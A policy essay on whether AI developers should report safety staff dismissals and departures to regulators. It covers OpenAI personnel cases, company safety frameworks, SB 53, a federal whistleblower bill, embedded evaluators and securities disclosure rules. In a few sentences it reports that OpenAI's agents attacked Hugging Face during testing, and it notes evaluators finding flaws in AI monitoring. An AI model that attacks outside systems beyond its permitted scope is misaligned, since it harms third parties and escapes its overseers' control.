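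On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All three dismissed researchers objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI says it wrote the terms with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The assessors may learn a lot about models, but nobody has asked them to look into the dismissals.

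California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It opens with the attack and the testing, not the dismissals. But Korbak worked on the investigation of the attack, and litigants can usually demand internal documents from each other, so the case might eventually reveal more about his role.

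### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

In an earlier case, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who worked on controlling future AI systems, over an alleged leak. He disputes that he leaked anything. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of his reply, he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

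Most of the detail came from a podcast interview Aschenbrenner gave about two months later. He said such exchanges were normal at OpenAI, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. Aschenbrenner also said he had taken concerns about the company's security to its board, and that the leak was a pretext. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that July that his concerns had not led to his departure.

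Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which specific act it was firing him for. He could then describe the act in public, and outsiders could judge whether it justified dismissal. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse, and suggests it may have influenced how the company handled the dismissals in 2026. If he is right, OpenAI learned that a vague explanation is safer than a specific one. But he is guessing at OpenAI's motive, and employers have ordinary legal reasons to say little about people they dismiss.

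No outside body had to hear about Aschenbrenner's case, which came before SB 53.

### Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the only director who had supported Altman, left in protest. Both men returned within days, according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua. All but one of the directors who had removed Altman lost their seats.

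The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. On March 8, 2024, sixteen weeks after Altman's removal, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but not the full report. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also criticized the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. Altman said that he should have handled a disagreement with one director "with more grace and care."

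In May 2024, six months after Altman's removal, the former director Helen Toner gave a different account in a podcast interview. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter and pointed to the law firm's conclusion that safety had not been the reason for the removal.

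Taylor's answer does not fully address Toner's claim, because WilmerHale's conclusion was about why the directors acted. Altman could have misinformed them about safety processes, as Toner alleges, even if they removed him mainly for other reasons. Toner had lost her seat in the dispute and may have wanted to justify her vote, while WilmerHale was working for the board that had replaced hers. Publishing the full report would probably help to settle the question, but OpenAI did not have to publish it or send it to a regulator. Because OpenAI was a private company, it was also not subject to the rules that require listed companies to announce a chief executive's departure.

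The position of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also became unclear afterwards. He had taken part in the decision to remove Altman and later said he regretted it. According to 24tv.ua, he kept his title for some time but reportedly never resumed his duties, and he left the company in May 2024. NSF would expect to be told if a principal investigator at a university stopped running a project for that long, whatever the reason.

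### Safety leaders who changed jobs or left

Safety teams sometimes change leaders without a dispute. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could help cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The team lost two leaders in nine months, and nobody reported misconduct by either.

The first was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was responsible for catastrophic risk at OpenAI. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it, and The Information reported the move. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, this happened just days before US senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns" at the company.

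Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry and stepped down the following spring. The public found out about three weeks later, in April 2025, when Candela posted on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He said he wanted to get back to building things after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity." The company had divided the team's work among several groups and put a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance. That reorganization arguably mattered more to outsiders than Candela's job change, and it became public in the same indirect way.

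Other senior staff announced their own departures and leave. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over safety research after an earlier team broke up, left for its rival Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported that work. Brockman went on leave the same month until the end of the year, calling it his first chance to relax since co-founding the company nine years earlier. A rule requiring companies to report every absence would cover many cases like his.

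Johannes Heidecke's departure as OpenAI's head of safety is the most recent case. On July 11, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. Nobody has reported any misconduct by Heidecke. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, but no evidence links his departure to the attack, and it would be unfair to infer a link from the timing.

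The reorganization could still interest a regulator, because the same executive would now be responsible for both producing new models and checking them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain material changes to its safety framework within 30 days. If OpenAI's framework didn't need changing, the company could replace its head of safety without telling the state.

### The cases compared

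All of these cases come from OpenAI. The press follows it more closely than most of its rivals, and several of its former employees have been willing to talk, so the table can't show whether other companies handle such matters better or worse. It also leaves out any case that OpenAI and the people involved have kept quiet. No AI law in force at the time appears to have required OpenAI to notify an outside body of any event in the table.

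| Case | What OpenAI said at the time | The person's account | What emerged later, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, removed and reinstated, November 2023 | He was not "consistently candid" with the board | He regretted how he handled one director and disagreed with Toner's recollection | Summary of a law firm's review, which OpenAI published; Toner's claims about safety processes, in an interview | 16 weeks for the summary; six months for the interview |
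| Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed, April 2024 | An alleged leak, according to press reports | He shared a harmless document, and the leak was a pretext | The act that OpenAI objected to, in his own interview | About two months |
| Aleksander Mądry, reassigned, July 2024 | No announcement | No accusation to answer | The reassignment, in a press report | Apparently days |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, changed roles, spring 2025 | No announcement | He wanted to return to hands-on work | The change, in his LinkedIn post; the reorganization, from a spokesperson | About three weeks |
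| Johannes Heidecke, left, July 2026 | A reorganization, according to press reports | No accusation to answer | Nothing further about the departure | None known |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, dismissed, around October 1, 2026 | They mishandled sensitive information | They deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation | Their accounts, in posts and a letter; the phone checks and Signal chats, in a press investigation | One week for their accounts; about three weeks for the investigation; OpenAI has not specified the further "breach of trust" |

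## The case for requiring personnel reports

OpenAI didn't have to explain any of these cases to a regulator. The argument that AI developers should have to report such things, at least when they bear on safety, runs roughly like this:

1. At each company, a few people decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release.
2. Everyone else relies on the honesty and judgement of those few.
3. If one of them turns out not to deserve that reliance, only the employer finds out.
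4. The employer has reasons to keep quiet.
5. An incident report reaches a regulator only after something has gone wrong with a model.
6. So the employer should have to tell an outside body when it makes a finding against one of these people, puts them on leave or disciplines them.

This case is a reconstruction from arguments that people make for other purposes, and they shouldn't be counted as supporters of the full case. SB 53 and the bills before Congress don't require personnel reports, though someone may well have proposed such a requirement elsewhere. The closest thing to a demand for one is the October letter in which Casar's group of House Democrats asked OpenAI about the three dismissed researchers. Their questions covered roughly what a personnel report would contain, but they concerned a single case and came weeks after the dismissals.

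The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the outside body could do something useful with the news. NSF can replace a project leader or cut the award, but SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over a company's staff. A notice would mostly help the office ask better questions, which may still be quite valuable if it asks about the right model in time.

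### Who approves safety decisions

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The report then goes to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it.

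They must send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts and receives reports that somebody has broken the rules. Staff can instead take a report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one board member. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may provide public notice," so a finding against the officer could stay inside the company.

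Anthropic promises to maintain the officer's post, but its rules on approval and governance don't cover a vacancy or a suspension. They don't name a deputy or set a deadline for a new appointment, and it is unclear whether the chief executive could approve a Risk Report alone in the meantime.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each deployment the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The person who makes the decision also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

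An empty seat on the advisory group need not delay a release, then, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the vacancy because the framework doesn't name the members, as Obsolete pointed out in 2025. The board committee's membership is easier to follow. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is joining the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs.

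OpenAI's procedure may have changed since then. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new framework was coming. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release, and said the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The 2025 framework sent every covered deployment to the group. The word "may" could mean that OpenAI has weakened this requirement, or only that the process now covers earlier stages of training.

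OpenAI's head of preparedness role shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who is in charge. After Candela stepped down in spring 2025, OpenAI was still advertising the role that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but he moved to other work about five months later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

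The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the whole team. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. It had not previously said which executive oversaw this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it, but it is unclear who, if anyone, took that title after Scandinaro. Mądry, who led the team until 2024, left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in October that he was returning to the company to work on safety risks with the chief scientist, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

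Google relies more on committees. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that an "appropriate corporate governance body" would review the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities, and that general release would require that body's approval. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. That April, Google DeepMind (2025) named its co-founder Shane Legg as leader of another body, the AGI Safety Council.

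The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a new section on governance. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable commentary, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement and has little accountability to outsiders. One person's suspension probably matters less where a committee makes the decisions. The claim that a few people make the decisions is therefore well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, but less so for Google.

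### Trust without a grant

NSF justifies its rule by saying that the lead researchers on a grant "are in a position of trust." If this only means that they look after public money, that reason has little relevance to a company that spends its investors' money.

Only one of the four factors that NSF must weigh when it receives a notice mentions the taxpayer. NSF would have reason to care about the other three, such as the safety of the people on the project, even if the money came from elsewhere. Wellcome and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are private charities, and they ask for notice earlier than NSF does.

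The charities and NSF chose the project and could have refused to pay for it, but the public never chose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. At least where a mistake could kill many people, those who bear a risk without having agreed to it have a stronger claim to know who is managing it. One could instead conclude that the public is owed no reports because it has placed no trust in the officer, but that conclusion is weaker when the public bears such a risk.

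This justification differs from NSF's and supports a narrower rule. NSF's rule extends to harassment unrelated to the grant, but a claim based on exposure to danger covers only conduct that could affect that danger.

AI companies already plan for the possibility that senior insiders will abuse their positions. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer restrict what malicious employees, "up to and including the company's CEO," can do with them. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if other developers don't.

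### What the employer knows and why it might keep quiet

An employer can usually see much more of its staff's conduct than a regulator can. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work once models can automate research, and to search those logs for "concerning behavior by insiders," among other things. OpenAI already monitors its internal systems for unusual activity.

Colleagues often know about these matters too, and outside assessors may hear about them, but the employer is often the only party that both knows and is free to speak. Apollo Research, one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI's models, is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,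 Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Employers have reasons to stay silent. If a company admits that its head of testing altered results, customers will wonder about its earlier models, and the accused person may sue. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web, so bad news about its management would be expensive. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that allegation, which arises from the behaviour of models rather than the handling of staff.

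Employers have some good reasons to stay silent, most importantly the privacy of someone who may be innocent. A legal duty to report could help an employer that wants to disclose but fears a lawsuit. Universities were once in a somewhat similar position. Before Congress acted in 2022, NIH could tell universities that they should report when personnel changed because of harassment, but it lacked clear authority to require them to.

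The person who leaves may want silence as much as the developer does. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October and explained why in *The Atlantic*, according to Infobae. Someone who had falsified one of those reports would have good reason not to write such an essay. Press coverage is therefore a poor substitute for a reporting duty when both the developer and the departing employee would prefer to say nothing.

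### Moving to a rival

Reporting could also inform a person's next employer. NIH's 2026 rules are meant to stop researchers from escaping an investigation by changing universities. The same reasoning applies to AI, where safety specialists move among a small number of companies. Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Scandinaro later left Anthropic to run preparedness at OpenAI. Both look like ordinary career moves, and nobody has reported misconduct by either man.

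The head of testing in the hypothetical case, who signed the altered scores, could resign before the law firm finishes its inquiry and take a job running tests for a rival. The AI laws do not require the old employer to warn the rival, and the employer's lawyers would probably advise against it. When the rival published test results, neither it nor the regulator would have any reason to doubt them.

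A personnel report wouldn't solve this by itself. If the regulator had to keep the report confidential, the rival would still hire the person without knowing about it, so the regulator would also need something like NIH's power to share the outcome. A smaller but more likely benefit is that a regulator overseeing both companies could look harder at the next tests the person runs. To do that, it would need either an early report or a rule requiring the employer to finish its investigation.

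The argument is weaker for people whose dismissal makes the news. Any company that considers hiring Korbak, Balesni or Wang already knows that OpenAI dismissed them. It lacks a reliable account of why, and a notice as vague as OpenAI's public statements wouldn't provide one. The argument applies mainly to people who resign quietly. The public record of disputes at OpenAI contains no clear example of a quiet resignation, but that would be true whether such resignations were common or had never happened.

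### Would reports on systems be enough?

Someone who accepts all of this might still object that a regulator should focus on the model and leave the staff to their employer. On this view, the company should correct the scores if they were wrong, and naming the person who altered them would only cause embarrassment.

Companies have already promised some corrections of this kind. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has promised to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined." Altered test scores would surely qualify. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy cases where the company departed from previously described precautions. Moran's bill would also cover near misses and certain dangerous capabilities, which weakens the premise that incident reports always arrive too late.

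If only one result is bad, the objection may well succeed. But the head of testing probably worked on other models too. A corrected report on the latest model gives a regulator no particular reason to reopen the earlier assessments, but news that the company has suspended the person who ran all of them does. Corrections also take time. OpenAI would update its report only after completing a new risk assessment, while the leave might begin in the first week. And at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally approve a corrected Risk Report, but that officer could be the person under suspicion.

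A legislature could get much of this benefit without naming anyone. It could require a developer to tell the regulator within days whenever the developer has reason to doubt the integrity of a safety assessment, and to list every other assessment that the same person or team worked on. This would protect an innocent head of testing better than a personnel report would, and would also catch honest mistakes, which a disciplinary trigger would miss. But without names, the regulator couldn't track the people involved when they changed employers. The rule might also miss an executive who bullies testers into softening their conclusions, since that can happen without anyone altering a score.

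## The case for relying on whistleblowers, outside assessors and securities law

People who doubt the need for personnel reports can point to channels that already exist. Employees can tell the authorities what a company hides. If an executive bullies a tester into softening a conclusion, for example, the tester can go to California's attorney general, and state law protects some testers who do. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and securities law requires listed companies to announce the departure of their top executives. If these channels bring out the facts that matter, a regulator would learn little more from personnel reports, which would add paperwork and put the names of possibly innocent people in a government file.

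### California's whistleblower rules

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a contract to prevent them. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but journalists are not listed.

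According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, but only a covered employee is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though according to the analysis it is unclear who qualifies. The engineer who noticed the altered test scores probably does, since testing is part of assessing risk, but someone in human resources who knows why the head of testing is away almost certainly doesn't.

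A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. If an employee reports through the company's internal channel, the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation and response, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

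California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Some advocates wanted broader whistleblower protections. One complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had "winnowed" the provisions to cover only certain people in certain parts of a company and a few kinds of threat. Other safety organizations, some funded by AI firms, answered that too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage.

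Even so, the law might work well in the invented case. If the company published the suspect scores, the engineer could reasonably suspect that it had made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits, and could send the raw logs to the attorney general that same week. A notice that the head of testing was on leave would arrive no sooner and contain much less information.

But the engineer has to choose to send them, because SB 53 protects employees who speak without requiring them to. It protects reports about dangers and violations, and a suspension is neither, so a colleague who knows only that the head of testing has gone, and suspects why, has nothing to report that the law clearly protects. If the scores appeared only in an internal document and the model turns out to be harmless, even the engineer may have no protection. A personnel report would reveal that last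 case if the company had already acted against someone.

### The federal whistleblower bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, whether or not they work on safety. It would cover reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model's weights, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement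 or any member of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, plus interest.

No contract could waive these rights. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, Institute for Law and AI, 2025) describes the May 2024 episode that this provision responds to. OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologized and said it would not enforce the terms, but the paper points out that the law still lets any developer propose similar ones.

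Bullock and Arnold's main argument for the bill is that it would place almost no burden on companies. A company would only have to refrain from retaliating against people who lawfully tell the government about wrongdoing. It would not have to file anything, delay a release or adopt any particular safety practice. Personnel reports would be more of a burden, because someone would have to decide which events qualify, write the notices and meet the deadlines. However, Bullock and Arnold don't discuss personnel reports, and they consider whistleblowers valuable no matter how many other sources of information a government has.

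Whistleblower law puts little burden on companies partly because the employee bears much of it. An engineer who reports a senior colleague risks years of litigation and a reputation for disloyalty in an industry with few employers, and may wait a long time for the double pay. Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. That programme shows how much insiders can reveal in a field that regulators already watch closely. But the SEC pays people to come forward, sometimes very large sums, while SB 53 and the federal bill offer only protection and compensation.

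The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an organization that supports insiders at AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill with amendments. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, its analysis of the text, find gaps in several places:

- The bill covers violations of federal law only, so it would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act as such.
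- It doesn't protect people who work for outside evaluators, though they may be the first to see that a developer has reported its test results selectively.
- It doesn't mention equity, which can be a large part of a senior employee's pay, or retaliation through an employee's visa.
- It doesn't protect someone who goes public after other channels have failed, or when a serious danger is imminent.
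- It imposes no fines for retaliation. The analysis proposes up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation.

Gitau and colleagues also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond," which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the invented case, the company has suspended the head of testing and hired a law firm but is still selling the model. Its lawyers would surely call that an appropriate response, and the engineer might lose protection.

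The bill is unlikely to pass soon. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. But PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still showed it in committee in July 2026, and no vote appears to have followed. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

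Even if the bill passed, it would not cover most of what a personnel report contains. It would protect a person who reports a danger, but it would not require anyone to tell a regulator how the company's inquiry ended or that the person under investigation had resigned.

### Assessors inside the companies

In theory, outside assessors don't depend on employees to volunteer information, because they can look for themselves. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

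Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted text. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

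Anthropic gives other assessors less access. The nonprofit SecureBio is doing a narrower review, of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic plans to add a middle level of access, at which assessors would receive more information and could publish without approval.

Neither account of METR's access mentions personnel matters. Risk assessment teams don't normally read disciplinary files, so METR's equivalent access probably doesn't include those files. But six people with desks at Anthropic would presumably notice if the Responsible Scaling Officer were absent for a month. None of the reported limits on publication clearly prevents METR from writing that the post was empty, although privacy law might affect what it could say about the person.

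METR would find it harder to learn the reason. It has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information, and when a company hires a law firm to investigate an employee, it will often claim privilege over the firm's report. In the invented case, METR might well discover that the scores didn't match the logs, but it might not be able to see the law firm's conclusion about who changed them.

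OpenAI's arrangements have been tighter. When METR evaluated a new OpenAI model in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial of deeper access. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own.

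The pilot that OpenAI announced on November 16 involves more people, but its four assessors work on separate, agreed subjects. According to a passage of the announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI may let the assessors examine saved versions of models, the code and data behind them, its monitoring systems and its technical documents, and talk to the staff who did the work, depending on the assessment. The passage doesn't mention personnel records. Transluce has only six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as thezvi notes.

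Critics have focused on whom the assessors may talk to. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms Apollo announced let OpenAI choose which staff Apollo speaks with and withhold information on grounds of security, technical infeasibility or intellectual property. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

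Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, that no standards exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

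These terms matter more for facts about people than about models. An assessor can test a model without anyone's help, but usually has to hear from the testers that an executive pressured them. An OpenAI employee who wants to report such pressure to Apollo may first have to reveal themselves to the company. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but an employee who had watched the dismissals might reasonably be cautious.

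Assessors also depend on the developer's continuing consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors and set the terms, and most of the reported agreements last weeks or months. If a head of testing resigned after Transluce's six weeks ended, its first assessment would not cover the resignation.

### What listed companies must announce

Securities law already requires some public reporting about senior people. Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges must disclose certain events to the SEC on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and anyone can read the filing. If a chief executive resigns on a Monday, the company must file by Friday.

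Item 5.02 of the form covers changes among directors and top officers. A company must report when any of the following retires, resigns or loses the position:

- the principal executive officer or the president;
- the principal financial, accounting or operating officer;
- anyone who performs similar functions;
- any "named executive officer," meaning one of the executives whose pay the company had to itemize in its latest disclosures. These are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three best-paid other executive officers.

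The company would have to report a head of safety's departure only if that person was one of those few highly paid executives, which requires a policy-making role in the company as a whole. At Alphabet, someone who runs safety testing for Google DeepMind would have to rank among the best-paid executive officers of the parent company. The head of testing in the invented case would almost certainly not qualify.

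Item 5.02 doesn't mention administrative leave, but SEC staff guidance partly covers it. When a principal financial officer temporarily hands over the job, the staff expect the company to report that the officer has temporarily stepped down and who has taken over, and to report again if the officer returns. The staff also treat an officer as terminated if the company removes the officer's duties but not the title. A chief executive's suspension would therefore probably require a filing, though a short absence in which nobody else took over might not.

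Under securities law, a company has to disclose that an officer has left and when, but not why. The filing for a chief executive who resigns after falsifying safety tests can be nearly identical to the filing for one who resigns for health reasons. NSF, by contrast, requires a university to explain why it has put a researcher on leave.

The rules are different for directors who leave in protest. If a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it and attach any letter the director wrote about the circumstances. The company must also give the director a copy of its account and a chance to reply, and file any reply within two business days of receiving it. The same procedure applies when a director is removed for cause.

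If OpenAI had been a listed company in November 2023, this rule would have required it to report Altman's removal and its date within days, though not the board's reasons. If Helen Toner had then resigned as a director over a disagreement about safety, she could have given her version in a public filing that same month, instead of in a podcast interview six months later. The rule is a good model for an AI law because it lets the person concerned correct the company's account at once and in the same place. But it covers directors, and few of the people who run safety tests are directors.

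### Which AI developers the form reaches

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed and file Form 8-K. OpenAI and Anthropic appear still to have been private at the start of December 2026. OpenAI has been preparing for a share sale, but the duty to file begins only when a company's registration for the sale takes effect. The SEC's public database of filings would confirm either company's status on a given day. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had planned to list in 2026. Once SpaceX has to file the form, Item 5.02 covers its top officers, who may not include anyone responsible for xAI's models. Foreign companies such as Alibaba can trade in New York under different reporting rules that don't require Form 8-K.

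The form has not applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, the two developers whose safety decisions rest most clearly with a few named officials. If either company went public, the form would cover its chief executive, who has a large part in the final decision on a model. Going public would not by itself extend the form to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's head of safety.

Listing on a stock exchange would also bring a developer's staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. Gitau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. An outside assessor who reported that a listed developer had deceived its investors about safety tests might therefore have protection that the federal whistleblower bill would not provide.

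### McDonald's and the dismissal of its chief executive

A truthful announcement can leave out a lot, as McDonald's showed in 2019. That November, its board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee that broke company policy. McDonald's told the public about the relationship and said he had shown poor judgement, which was more than Item 5.02 required. Under his separation agreement, the company treated the dismissal as "without cause," so he kept share-based pay he would otherwise have lost.

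The following July, McDonald's received an anonymous report about a relationship between Easterbrook and a second employee. The company investigated again, found that he had concealed several relationships during the first inquiry, and sued him to recover the money. He later returned shares and cash worth about $105 million.

In January 2023, the SEC found that Easterbrook had misled investors by staying silent when he knew or recklessly ignored that his silence would make the company's statements about his departure wrong. He accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a listed company, without admitting or denying the findings.

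The SEC also found fault with McDonald's because the statement it sent shareholders before their annual vote did not explain that the company had used its discretion in treating the dismissal as without cause. The SEC did not fault the original announcement of his departure. It imposed no penalty because the company had cooperated and recovered the money. Two of the commissioners objected even to this finding, arguing that the disclosure rules did not clearly require such an explanation.

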